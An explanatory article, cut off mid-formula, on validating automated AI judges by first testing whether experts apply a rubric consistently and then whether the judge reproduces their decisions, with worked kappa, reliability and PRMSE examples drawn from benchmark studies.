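# Validating an automated judge in two steps: expert consistency, then fidelity to expert decisions

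## What an automated judge does and what the two tests ask

An automated judge is an AI model, or a program built around one, that grades answers written by other AI systems. It applies a rubric, a set of written grading criteria, and returns a score or a label such as "met" or "not met". Researchers use judges for free-text answers, which a computer cannot grade by matching them against a key because two good answers may share hardly a sentence. Two-step validation is a way to find out whether such a judge can stand in for human experts. Researchers first check whether experts who apply the rubric separately reach the same decisions (expert consistency). They then check whether the judge also reaches those decisions on answers that nobody used while building it (judge fidelity).

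It can be hard to decide whether an answer matches the reference. *ENC-QA* (Pyo, Arndt and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on reading electronic nautical charts. For one question, the reference answer was "depth contour", a line that joins points of equal water depth. The model answered "contour line", which on a land map joins points of equal height. The answer names the right kind of line but doesn't specify depth. One human annotator accepted it and another rejected it. The automated judge accepted it.

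The two annotators disagree about how specific a term has to be, so whether the judge was right depends on which annotator one asks. A rubric can specify this in advance. In other cases from the same comparison, the annotators agreed with each other and the judge gave the opposite label. Those are the judge's errors, and they need a different remedy.

Someone has to decide on one label for the chart answer before anyone can check whether the judge labelled it correctly. Settling such a disagreement between experts is called adjudication, and it is usually done by a senior expert or by majority vote. The cases with adjudicated labels and the cases on which the experts agreed from the start make up the gold set, which developers use to tune and test a judge.

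Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, built a gold set for medical advice in Japan. They took 79 conversations from HealthBench, a 2025 collection from OpenAI in which physicians wrote the grading criteria, and adapted them to Japanese healthcare. For each conversation, two physicians read one AI answer and marked every criterion as met or not met. Where they disagreed, or where the wording of a criterion had since changed, a group centred on the physician co-authors decided the final label. This produced 997 labelled decisions from 77 conversations, which the team used to test nine candidate judges. The team acknowledges a weakness in the set, which is that the physicians graded the answers in the same sitting in which they reviewed the criteria, while they were still helping to shape the rubric. A new panel given only the finished rubric might have interpreted it differently.

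Developers also have to set aside some gold labels as a held-out test set, which they use only to measure the judge. Tuning a judge means running it, checking where it disagrees with the experts, rewriting its instructions and running it again. After enough rounds, it will do well on the cases used for tuning, even if it does badly on others. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark, trained a judge on physicians' labels for answers from 12 AI models, then measured it on 82,500 decisions about answers from 11 other models.

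### Why evaluators use judges

Expert grading is slow. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI models do professional work such as preparing spreadsheets and slide decks. A grader from the relevant occupation saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and ranked the pieces. Each comparison took over an hour on average. For each of the seven models tested, the study design specified nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in total. Grading one model would take one person about a year of full-time work.

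Most rubric decisions take far less than an hour, but there are more of them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded 3,474 of the AI-written overviews that Google returns for medical questions. It used 41,180 criteria and sent each one to the judge in a separate request. A physician who spent half a minute on each criterion would need about 340 hours, and checking expert consistency requires a second physician to grade at least a sample. The commercial judges that Hisada and colleagues tried cost roughly 0.1 to 0.6 US cents per decision. The open model they chose as their main judge made about 6,500 decisions an hour on one graphics processor, so it would need a little over six hours for all 41,180 criteria.

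The saving is useful only if the experts would have given the same labels. Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automated grader and found it faster and cheaper than their professionals, but they still call it experimental and recommend grading by human comparison.

### The two tests

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) phrases the two tests as questions. The first is "Can experts apply the standards consistently?", where the standards are the rubric. The second is "Can the automated judge reproduce expert decisions?"

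To test whether experts apply the rubric consistently, researchers have several specialists label the same AI responses without seeing one another's labels. If agreement is too low, senior experts review the disagreements for ambiguities in the rubric or the labelling instructions and revise the wording. Once experts can apply the rubric consistently, its text is fixed and only the judge may be changed. A senior expert adjudicates the remaining disagreements. The judge then labels the held-out responses, and the researchers compare its labels with the adjudicated ones.

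Goldfarb and colleagues built a judge of AI news reporting. One of its criteria requires the grader to decide whether each source cited in an AI response is a state-controlled outlet. The Russian broadcaster RT and the Chinese agency Xinhua count as state-controlled. The BBC does not, because it keeps its editorial independence even though it receives public money. To test expert consistency, two specialists independently review the same list of citations to see whether they flag the same outlets. The test of judge fidelity checks whether the judge flags the outlets that the specialists flagged.

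Others have run the same two checks under different names. Zheng and colleagues call them physician-physician reproducibility and judge-physician fidelity, and also check whether the ranking of AI models stays the same with a stricter or more lenient judge. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when a user disagrees with them, did the checks in the opposite order. One expert labelled 320 responses using the same codebook as the judge. A second expert then labelled 100 of those responses without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. The study rightly reports the two comparisons separately, since one tests the judge and the other tests the codebook. But it compared the judge with only one expert's labels, which nobody adjudicated.

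Researchers in educational testing spent decades comparing examiners' marks with each other, and later with those of essay-scoring software, before anyone gave a rubric to a language model. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) summarize that literature as finding that trained markers of high-stakes essays do not converge on a single true score, and that any agreement they reach comes from training and adjudication. A poor first result for expert consistency is therefore no reason to give up on a rubric, since it may only mean that the markers have not yet learned to interpret it the same way.

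### Reliability and validity

Two terms from educational testing also help in judging how much the tests show. Reliability is whether repeated measurement gives the same result. Validity is whether the measurement captures what it is meant to capture. Christodoulou and Wheadon, in *The black box of AI assessment*, explain the difference with a ten-word spelling test. Any competent marker will give a pupil the same mark, so the marking is highly reliable. But the mark is a poor measure of whether the pupil can write, because spelling is a small part of writing.

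A spelling test would easily pass two-step validation. Two teachers would agree on every word, and a simple computer program would agree with them on words it had never marked before. If a school reported the result as "writing ability", the agreement figures would not reveal the mistake. Christodoulou and Wheadon give a more extreme example, an AI judge that measures only essay length and whose scores would be perfectly repeatable.

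The two authors work for a company that sells AI-assisted marking to schools, and they offer their AI judges' agreement with people as a sign of validity. They report that two people comparing pieces of creative writing pick the same one about 85% of the time, and that the AI judges agree with people 82–83% of the time. They also look beyond the marking itself and find that the AI judges' scores rise with children's age, steeply at first and then more slowly, as earlier research on children's writing found. This is the right kind of evidence, but children's essays probably also get longer with age, so it does less to rule out the length-counting judge than it otherwise would.

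Agreement among automated judges can rise without their grades getting closer to what people would decide. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) had five AI judges apply a rubric, found the criteria on which they most often differed, and had an AI model clarify their wording. The process used no human labels. The judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with humans.

People can also agree and be wrong, sometimes because the rubric is wrong. In one HealthBench conversation, the user asks about calling an air ambulance for a patient with severe chest pain and falling blood pressure. One criterion deducted eight points from any answer that explained what to do before emergency services arrived. That is good advice, so the points evidently had the wrong sign. Two physicians could immediately agree that an answer met this criterion, and a judge could agree with both of them, but a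 good answer would still lose eight points. Hisada and colleagues found the error and reversed the sign.

A criterion that is sound in one country can also be useless in another. In a different chest-pain conversation, originally written in Brazilian Portuguese, the machine-translated rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers. The judge found that none of 54 AI answers for Japanese users met this requirement, but 48 did after the physicians replaced the Brazilian numbers with Japan's 119.

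Experts on a panel may make the same mistake even with a sound rubric, because they have often had similar training. Goldfarb and colleagues concede that "expert consensus is not the same as objective truth". They leave open whether another equally qualified panel would have produced materially different labels.

A judge can show high fidelity to a gold set whose labels depend on which experts happened to grade it. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report that physicians grading AI answers against HealthBench's written criteria disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Most of those cases had only two or three graders, and the label on a split case may well depend on who they were.

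In the Thai bar examination study by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, three qualified examiners marked the same law essays out of ten, using the official grading regulation. Their marks were close on two of the three questions. On the third, some essays reached the correct conclusion without citing the deciding section of the law, an omission the regulation does not cover. Two examiners gave these essays between 6 and 8, and the other gave 1 or 2. When 26 AI models marked the same essays, 22 gave marks in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and none reproduced the strict examiner's marks. Most of those models look like faithful judges when measured against the majority, but the same marks would have counted as errors if the panel had included two strict examiners and one lenient one.

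## Why both tests are needed and why the experts come first

A validation has four possible outcomes, because the experts may or may not be consistent and the judge may or may not reproduce their labels. The same judge fidelity score may be due to a poor judge in one study and a vague rubric in another.

Most of the figures below are Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two raters agree beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Krippendorff's alpha has the same two reference points and can handle more than two raters.

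### The four outcomes

If the experts agree with one another and the judge agrees with them, the judge can take a rater's place on answers of the kind tested. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests AI models for undesirable behaviour, comes close to meeting both conditions. Two people independently decided whether each of 90 responses broke a given rule. They agreed on 88.9% of the responses (kappa 0.76), and the judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71). In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts checked the judges for three different scores. On the memorization score, the judge's kappa of 0.77 fell within the experts' own range of 0.62 to 0.88, but that range is so wide that a much worse judge would also have passed.

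If the experts agree with one another but the judge departs from them, the judge is at fault, and its developers can keep tuning it with the labels they have. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examines three earlier studies of judges in software engineering. In one, three people rated each of 1,163 code summaries from 1 to 5. All three gave the same score for how adequately the summary covered the code on 51% of the Java summaries and 32% of the Python ones. Even on the summaries where all three agreed, GPT-4-turbo, the best judge in the original study, fell significantly short of matching them. The rubric can hardly be the cause, since three people working separately had read it the same way.

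The results are most likely to mislead when the judge matches the gold labels but the experts do not match each other. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the study of chatbots under challenge, one set of labels recorded whether the chatbot kept authority for itself, passed it to an outside source or yielded to the user. The judge's kappa with the first expert was 0.78, while the second expert, using the same codebook, reached only 0.56 with the first. The judge may have applied the codebook more carefully than the second expert did, or it may happen to share the first expert's reading of it. The fidelity figure can't distinguish between these explanations, so it supports only the narrower claim that the judge reproduces one person's labels.

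In the fourth case both figures are low. The same study also labelled whether the chatbot maintained, softened, abandoned or replaced its original claim. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and the first expert, and 0.54 between the two experts. The study infers that much of the difficulty lies in the fine distinctions between labels and not in the judge. This has some support, because merging "maintained" with "softened" and "abandoned" with "replaced" raised both figures to 0.67. But when the two experts chose the same one of the four labels, the judge chose it only 44.9% of the time. If vague labels were the only problem, the judge should have done well on these responses. The judge evidently had a separate problem, which the two similar kappas did not reveal.

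In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) reported a similar pair of figures but interpreted them more strictly. They had AI agents explain circuits, groups of components inside a language model that together carry out a task. Two people and two AI judges graded the same explanations. To compare people with judges, the researchers used the stricter grade from each pair. On whether the agent had worked out the overall task, kappa was 0.96 between the two people and 0.86 between people and judges. On its description of a component's role, the figures were 0.80 and 0.75.

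The third criterion was whether the agent's proposed experiment would test its hypothesis. Kappa was only 0.46 between the two people and 0.48 between people and judges. An agent might propose switching off a component to see whether the output changes. This would show that the component matters but not how it works, so graders have to decide how much credit a partial test deserves. Khan and colleagues dropped this criterion from their official metrics, used human ratings for their main findings about it, and kept the judges' scores only as a diagnostic. If they had only compared the judges with people, they might have spent weeks rewriting the judges' instructions to improve agreement on a criterion on which people themselves disagreed.

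Low figures on both tests don't always mean disagreement, though. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators rated AI reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Their alpha for comprehensiveness was 0.09, and three AI judges correlated with the annotators' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. Yet across the five-point criteria, the annotators' ratings were within a point of each other 87–91% of the time. Almost every rating was a 4 or a 5, so chance alone would produce most of that agreement, and there was little variation for a judge to track. The paper treats the result as a reason not to replace people with a judge. A safer reading is that this sample could not test a judge on quality at all, and that such a test would need to include some bad legal reasoning.

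### How a judge can agree with experts more than they agree with each other

Many researchers treat the experts' agreement with one another as an upper limit for the judge. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), in which three people and a judge scored work that participants had made with AI models, calls it "the practical ceiling". The real limit is higher, and we can calculate the difference with simple arithmetic.

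Suppose a criterion has two labels, "met" and "not met", and every case has a correct one. An expert gives the wrong label with probability e and the judge with probability j, and their errors are independent. They agree if both are right, which has probability (1 − e)(1 − j). They also agree if both are wrong, which has probability ej, because with only two labels two wrong answers must match. Therefore

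agreement = (1 − e)(1 − j) + ej.

If two experts are each wrong 15% of the time, they agree on 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5% of cases. A perfect judge agrees with each expert 85% of the time, since it differs only where the expert is wrong. Any judge that makes fewer errors than the experts will agree with an expert more often than a second expert would.

The label the judge has to match also matters. If three such experts vote, the majority label is wrong in only about 6% of cases.

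| Grader's error rate | Agreement with one expert | Agreement with a majority of three experts |
|---|---|---|
| 15%, the same as an expert | 74.5% | 80.7% |
| 10% | 78.0% | 85.1% |
| 0% | 85.0% | 93.9% |

A judge as error-prone as the experts thus agrees with their majority 80.7% of the time, while the experts agree with each other 74.5% of the time. The judge seems six points better than the experts even though it is no more accurate. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* makes this uneven comparison, and so does *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, which compares the judge's agreement with the combined label of five experts to the agreement between pairs of individual experts.

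He and colleagues propose a fairer comparison. They hold out one human rater, measure how well that person agrees with the combined label of the others, repeat this for every rater, and use the result as the standard for the judge. On all three of their benchmarks, the best judge from the original study fell below this standard overall. They also explain why judges can appear to outperform people on the most disputed items. Selecting items because certain raters disagreed on them guarantees that those raters agree poorly, while an outside rater's scores play no part in the selection. When they put a human rater in the judge's place on disputed code summaries, that person showed the same apparent advantage as GPT-4-turbo.

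The formula can also be used to estimate error rates from agreement rates. If two experts agree with probability H, then 1 − 2e is the square root of 2H − 1. The annotators in *EUDAIMONIA* agreed on 88.9% of responses, which gives an error rate of about 6% each. The judge's 86.7% agreement with them then implies that it was wrong about 8% of the time. These estimates are rough because they come from only 90 responses, but they are easier to interpret than two kappas.

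This assumes that errors are independent, which they often aren't among experts with similar training. Agreement is 1 − e − j + 2b, where e and j are the two graders' error rates and b is the probability that both are wrong at once. Two experts who agree 85% of the time could each be wrong on 8% of cases if their errors are independent, or on 15% if half of each expert's errors fall on cases the other also gets wrong. We can't distinguish these two situations from the agreement rate alone.

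A judge that shares an expert's errors can score higher on agreement with that expert than a more accurate judge. If the expert is wrong 15% of the time, a judge that copies every decision, including the mistakes, agrees with the expert on 100% of cases, while a judge that is always right agrees on 85%.

### The ceiling for numerical scores

For numerical scores the corresponding result comes from classical test theory, the standard statistical model of exam marking. It treats each score as a true score plus random error, where the true score is the average that a very large pool of markers would give. Reliability has a precise meaning here: it is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in true scores. The formula is

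observed correlation = true correlation × √(expert reliability × judge reliability).

If an expert's reliability is 0.64, even a judge that reproduces the true scores exactly will correlate with that expert at only √0.64 = 0.80. Two such experts correlate with each other at 0.64. Averaging their scores cancels part of their error and raises the reliability to 2 × 0.64 / (1 + 0.64) = 0.78, which raises the judge's maximum correlation to about 0.88.

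Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, calculated such ceilings for two public collections of student essays. Two people had marked each essay, and the automated scorer had to predict the average or sum of their marks. Uto used quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa that counts large misses much more than small ones, and calculated one ceiling for a scorer that knows the true scores and another for a scorer with as much random error as a single human marker. The second ceiling is the natural target if the software is to replace one of two markers.

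| Essay collection | Two markers with each other | Scorer as accurate as one marker | Perfect scorer | Stronger published model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP, average of 8 essay tasks | 0.754 | 0.805 | 0.926 | 0.817 |
| ELLIPSE, average of 6 traits | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.816 | 0.685 |

On ELLIPSE, a set of essays by learners of English, the published model scores far above the agreement between markers, but a perfect scorer would still do better by 0.13. Treating that agreement as the ceiling would therefore wrongly suggest that the problem is solved. On ASAP, the published model barely exceeds the level of a single marker. These comparisons are approximate because the published models' tests used slightly different target scores or divided the data differently. In simulations where Uto knew the true scores, the estimated ceiling stayed within about 0.01 of the actual limit, even with markers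 so erratic that their agreement was 0.48. However, the simulated markers made independent errors. If real markers share a bias, it will inflate their agreement and make the estimated ceiling too high.

Noise in the experts' scores also makes it hard to compare judges across studies. In *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) simulated 10,000 test answers with known true scores, along with human raters of varying quality. One automated system's scores correlated with the true scores at 0.91. The same scores correlated at 0.69 with the average of two poor raters, who correlated with each other at 0.40, and at 0.86 with the average of two good raters, who correlated with each other at 0.80. The formula above predicts both results. Subtracting the raters' agreement with each other from the system's agreement with them, a common way to allow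 for rater quality, didn't help, because the difference still varied from 0.05 to 0.30.

Loukina and colleagues recommend a measure that corrects for this noise, the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE). An evaluator first averages the squared differences between the judge's scores and an expert's. Part of that average comes from the expert's own random error, which the evaluator estimates from answers that two experts scored and then subtracts. The remainder is the judge's error in predicting the true scores. The evaluator divides it by the variance of the true scores and subtracts the result from 1 to get the PRMSE. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the judge does no better than giving every answer the average score.

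For example, suppose an expert's scores have a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.64, so 0.64 of the variance is real and 0.36 is error. If the judge's average squared difference from the expert is 0.46, subtracting the 0.36 of error leaves 0.10, and the PRMSE is 1 − 0.10/0.64 = 0.84. Without the correction, the judge would appear to explain only 54% of the variance.

*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) describes an English test for schoolchildren in which two human raters correlated at 0.82 on a picture-description task. After correction, the automated scores correlated with the true scores at 0.99, which means that their uncorrected correlation with one rater was about 0.90, well above the raters' correlation with each other. The PRMSE was 0.99. But Casabianca and colleagues also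 found an item with a PRMSE of only 0.25 and a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.86, high enough for most testing programmes to accept the system. They found no widely accepted threshold for PRMSE, and the double scoring it requires costs money. The correction also doesn't remove a mistake that the whole pool of experts shares, because the true score is defined as that pool's average.

### The case for testing the experts first

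The order of the tests matters because teams change things when a result is poor. If a team changed nothing between the tests, it would get the same figures in either order.

Suppose a team tunes the judge to labels from one expert or a small panel before checking whether experts agree. If another panel would have labelled many of the cases differently, some of the tuning will have trained the judge to copy the original labellers' habits. For example, a judge tuned on the strict examiner's marks in the Thai bar examination study would apply a harsh penalty that isn't in the grading regulation. The held-out test set wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same examiner would have marked it.

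The team then tests its experts, finds that they disagree, and clarifies the rubric. The gold labels were based on the old wording, so the experts have to label the cases again. The team also has to rewrite the judge's instructions, and the earlier fidelity figure applies only to the old judge and rubric. If the team looked through the held-out cases to find out what was unclear, it needs new held-out cases as well. Merging labels doesn't require relabeling, because the old labels can be converted to the coarser scheme, as in the study of chatbots under challenge. Splitting a label or moving the line between two labels does require new decisions from experts.

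A reasonable objection is that noisy labels often do little harm in training. Loukina and colleagues review research in which systems trained on randomly noisy labels did about as well as systems trained on clean ones. In one study they cite, a system trained on labels from several non-experts did better on average than one trained on a single expert's labels. Random errors differ from one label to the next, so a system trained on many labels tends to learn what the labels have in common.

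The same research found that systematic errors do much more damage, and a single expert who consistently reads the rubric in an unusual way will produce them. The objection is therefore a good reason to have several people label cases, but a weak reason to skip the first test, because a team needs several experts' labels on the same cases to find out which sort of error it has. Even if the judge tolerates noise in its training labels, noise in the test labels still distorts the measurement of its fidelity.

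### Labels, averages and rankings

How consistent the experts need to be depends on what the evaluators want to claim. Claims about individual answers need the most consistency. If a developer withdraws a piece of medical advice because a judge marked it unsafe, that particular label has to be right, and being right on average is not enough. If each expert is wrong 15% of the time, about one label in seven is wrong, and a majority vote of three experts still gets about one in sixteen wrong. Such claims need experts who agree almost unanimously on the criterion, or several experts for each gold label.

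Grading errors cancel out in an average only if they balance. Random errors in numerical scores mostly do, but errors in yes-or-no labels may not. Suppose an AI model truly meets a criterion in 90% of its answers, and graders mislabel 15% of cases whichever label is correct. They will record a pass rate of 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78%. Labelling more answers won't bring the figure closer to 90%, because graders have many more good answers to mark down by mistake than bad ones to mark up. An evaluator who knows the error rates can correct for this. Otherwise, an accurate published pass rate requires experts who rarely err, or whose errors in the two directions are about equal in number.

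Rankings can tolerate more grading error. If a second model truly meets the criterion in 80% of its answers, the same graders will record 71%. The gap shrinks from ten points to seven, but the better model is still ahead.

The best evidence that rankings stay much the same when assessors disagree comes from research on search engines. In TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, assessors decide which documents are relevant to a query. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) examined how the results change when different assessors make those decisions. The assessors differed a great deal. According to *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012), one assessor's selection contained about 65% of the documents that another called relevant, and the other rejected about 35% of that selection. EIREX found nearly the same disagreement among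 its own assessors. Voorhees had three independent sets of judgments for 48 topics and ranked the competing systems under different combinations of them.

The system rankings hardly changed. TREC gives a mean Kendall's tau of 0.938 between them, so about 97% of system pairs stayed in the same order. (A later paper lists 0.890 for Voorhees's study, or about 94% of pairs.) The scores did change, and Voorhees warns in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that a system's absolute score depends on the assessor.

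*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with modern search systems, four grades of relevance and short queries without explanation, such as "dog day afternoon meaning", which could be about the phrase or the film. Agreement between the original and new assessors was very poor, with kappas of 0.11 to 0.19, yet the system rankings from the two sets of judgments still correlated at about 0.90. But some systems built on large language models lost several places under the new judgments, and the leading systems scored about as well as human assessors did, so the collection could no longer separate the best systems. *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* (2015) notes that the early reassuring studies used yes-or-no judgments, and cites later work in which disagreement did affect comparisons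 on graded scales.

These results suggest that a ranking can tolerate some error if two conditions hold. First, every system must be scored against the same labels. When Loukina and colleagues scored each simulated system against a different pair of raters, some nearly perfect systems ranked below mediocre ones on one common measure. Second, the errors must not favour particular systems. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, the judge gave work made with OpenAI's GPT models an average of 3.85 where people gave 3.52, and work made with Anthropic's Claude models 3.56 where people gave 3.40. The judge scored both too high, but GPT by about twice as much, which widened the gap between them from 0.12 to 0.29. A bias of that size would reverse the order of two models if people slightly preferred the one the judge favoured less.

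Researchers haven't agreed on how high kappa must be for experts to be consistent enough to support each kind of claim. A team can test this on its own data as Voorhees did, by recomputing the result with each expert's labels in turn. If the leading model changes when one qualified expert replaces another, the team can't yet say which model is best, however faithfully the judge reproduces either expert's decisions.

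## Testing whether experts apply the rubric the same way

Calculating how much the experts agree takes minutes, but the result depends heavily on earlier decisions about who the experts are, which labels they may use, how they practise and which answers they see.

### Turning criteria into labels

Each criterion needs a fixed set of labels and a rule for doubtful cases. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the team that built the news judge described earlier, specialists labelled single claims from AI news answers as true or false. They were told to use "false" only where evidence clearly contradicted the claim, and "true" otherwise, even in ambiguous cases. Their alpha was still only 0.39, mostly because they differed over how strictly to apply the standard. A default label doesn't specify how much doubt is enough to use it. For example, one claim said that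 "most states" openly see a serious legitimacy problem in the structure of the UN Security Council, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether the evidence covered "most".

The experts also have to label the same units. In *NewsBench*, an AI model first split each answer into claims so that everyone judged the same list. If experts pick out the claims themselves, they can disagree about which claims to label, and kappa can't include a claim that only one of them marked. In that case, researchers usually measure how much the marked passages overlap.

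A harder choice is how many grades to allow. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI research agents, which search the web and write long reports, against 2,593 criteria for 101 requests. Nine annotators graded 303 reports, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and three AI judges did the same. The paper measured agreement between the judges and the annotators with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For a given label, precision is the share of the judge's labels that match the annotator's, and recall is the share of the annotator's labels that the judge reproduces. Macro F1 is the average F1 over all labels.

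With three grades, macro F1 was between 0.53 and 0.57. When Sharma and colleagues counted every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", it rose to between 0.72 and 0.76. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good systems from bad ones.

However, much of that gain is arithmetic. Merging two grades can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. Random guessing also scores 17 points higher in macro F1 with two grades (0.50) than with three (0.33), if all grades are equally common. Rescaling the study's averages so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1 gives about 0.32 for three grades and 0.46 for two. Two grades still score higher, but this correction is rough because the grades were probably not equally common, and the study doesn't report kappa. The study also compared judges with people, and two experts might handle a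 middle grade better than a judge does.

The two-grade scale doesn't distinguish an answer that half meets a requirement from one that ignores it, so a developer whose system improved from ignoring requirements to half meeting them would see no gain in score. In the three-grade scheme, a partially satisfied criterion earns half its points. Merging the grades therefore lowered every system's score, from 67.7% to 61.5% for Gemini, 66.4% to 59.7% for OpenAI, and 56.6% to 48.7% for Perplexity, but the ranking stayed the same. Merging has the opposite effect on criteria that deduct points for errors, because a report that partly commits the error loses half the points under three grades and none under two. A team that wants two grades should therefore decide separately for rewards and penalties where the middle cases go.

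The team can often avoid the middle grade by splitting the criterion. Many answers will half meet "compares the two products and recommends one", but an expert can answer yes or no for each part. If that doesn't work, it's safer to collect three grades and merge them later if necessary, since nobody can recover three grades from two.

The wording of the criteria also affects agreement. When Sharma and colleagues added short examples to their criteria, agreement between automated judges and people rose by one to four points. It fell by 15 to 22 points when they had an AI model expand the criteria with extra qualifiers and examples. They suspect the rewriting shifted the criteria's meaning and emphasis.

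### Recruiting and training the experts

The people who wrote the rubric shouldn't be the ones to test it. They know what they meant, so they can agree on points that the text leaves out, whereas the judge has only the text. In *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff has an investigator write the instructions and coders apply them independently. If a coder invents a new label, the investigator treats it only as a suggestion for improving the instructions. Wilde and colleagues similarly have senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals write the standards and settle difficult cases, while subject specialists do the labelling. The specialists who labelled the held-out citations had taken no part in developing the guidelines.

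A team can also distort the result by recruiting only people who already think like the rubric's authors. This raises agreement without making the rubric clearer. Goldfarb and colleagues give every candidate practice cases, some with known scores and some ambiguous, and assess how thoroughly the candidate reasons rather than whether the answers match their own. They also choose panels with a range of professional backgrounds and viewpoints.

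Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a practical guide for software teams, compares panels of different sizes. Using one expert is fast, but the judge inherits that person's biases. Two experts can reveal disagreements but can't break ties. Three or more, preferably an odd number, can settle yes-or-no labels by majority. If a team has only one expert, the guide suggests that person relabel a random 10% of the examples a week later without seeing the earlier labels. Since the guide recommends 30 to 50 examples in total, this check would cover only three to five, which is far too few. The check also wouldn't reveal an expert who labels consistently but reads the rubric differently from everyone else.

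Using three experts instead of two barely reduces precision, even if the total number of labels stays the same. With 300 labels in total, two experts can each label 150 answers, or three can each label 100. If pairs of experts agree on 85% of answers, and passes and fails are equally common, the margin of error on kappa is about 0.11 for either panel. With three experts, researchers can also see whether disagreement is spread across the panel or comes from one person. In the Thai bar examination study, two examiners would have either agreed closely or disagreed sharply on the third question, depending on which two the researchers had picked.

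Before the real test, the experts label practice cases, compare their labels and discuss the differences. James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, that new annotators vary more than experienced ones and become more consistent with feedback, well-chosen examples and repetition. In *NewsBench*, alpha for classifying the type of a news source rose from 0.74 to 0.82 on the development cases after the team refined its guidelines. The final figure has to come from fresh cases, as it did in *NewsBench*, because experts who have discussed a case will probably agree on it the next time. Anything they settle in discussion also has to go into the written rubric. Otherwise the judge will lack that information and fail the fidelity test, even though the experts pass the consistency test.

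Working conditions can also affect agreement. James reports that flat fees per item reward speed, and that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments, which can raise agreement for the wrong reasons. For example, two hurried experts who both pass anything that looks professional will agree often. Hourly pay at a realistic pace removes some of the pressure to rush.

### Keeping the labels independent

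The team hides each expert's labels from the other experts, and should also hide which AI model wrote each answer, since experts may share expectations about particular models. In both Goldfarb et al. and the Chrome guide, experts write a short reason for each label. This slows the experts down, but the team will need the reasons to find out why two experts differed.

The Chrome guide suggests saving time by having an AI model draft the labels and reasons for the experts to check and correct. This undermines a test of expert consistency, though it may be reasonable for producing training examples. Suppose two experts working alone would agree on 85% of answers, with a kappa of 0.70, and the AI model makes about as many errors as they do. If each expert accepts the draft unread on a random half of the answers, both will accept it on a quarter of them and agree there automatically. Kappa rises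 to about 0.78, although the experts understand the rubric no better. The drafts also pull the gold labels towards the AI model's own labels, which will inflate the score of any judge built on a similar model.

### Sampling rare failures

If most answers pass, a random sample will contain few failures, and the experts' agreement on failures will be measured from only a few cases. When Wilde and colleagues ran their finished judge on four AI models, it marked between 0.85% and 4.3% of each model's claims as false. At those rates, a random sample of 300 claims would contain only about 3 to 13 false ones. They therefore built their test set of about 300 claims so that 20%, or roughly 60, were unsupported. Goldfarb and colleagues also oversample rare labels when they test expert consistency.

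To oversample failures, the team needs to guess which answers fail before the experts label them. If the guesses come from an early version of the judge, the sample will contain few of the failures that the judge misses. Drawing some cases from user complaints or weaker AI models makes this less likely. The team shouldn't choose answers because earlier raters disagreed about them, since He and colleagues showed that this selection alone lowers measured agreement.

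### Calculating agreement

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, Po, with the agreement expected by chance, Pe:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates Pe by multiplying the two experts' shares for each label and adding the products. Pe is how often the experts would agree if each kept their own proportion of passes and fails but assigned them at random.

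Consider two samples of 100 answers. Experts A and B agree on 85 answers in each.

| Sample | Both pass | Only A passes | Only B passes | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures rare | 80 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Balanced | 43 | 8 | 7 | 42 |

In the sample with rare failures, A passes 88 answers and B passes 87. Chance agreement is 0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.781, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781) = 0.31. In the balanced sample, A passes 51 and B passes 50. Chance agreement is 0.51 × 0.50 + 0.49 × 0.50 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

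Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De,

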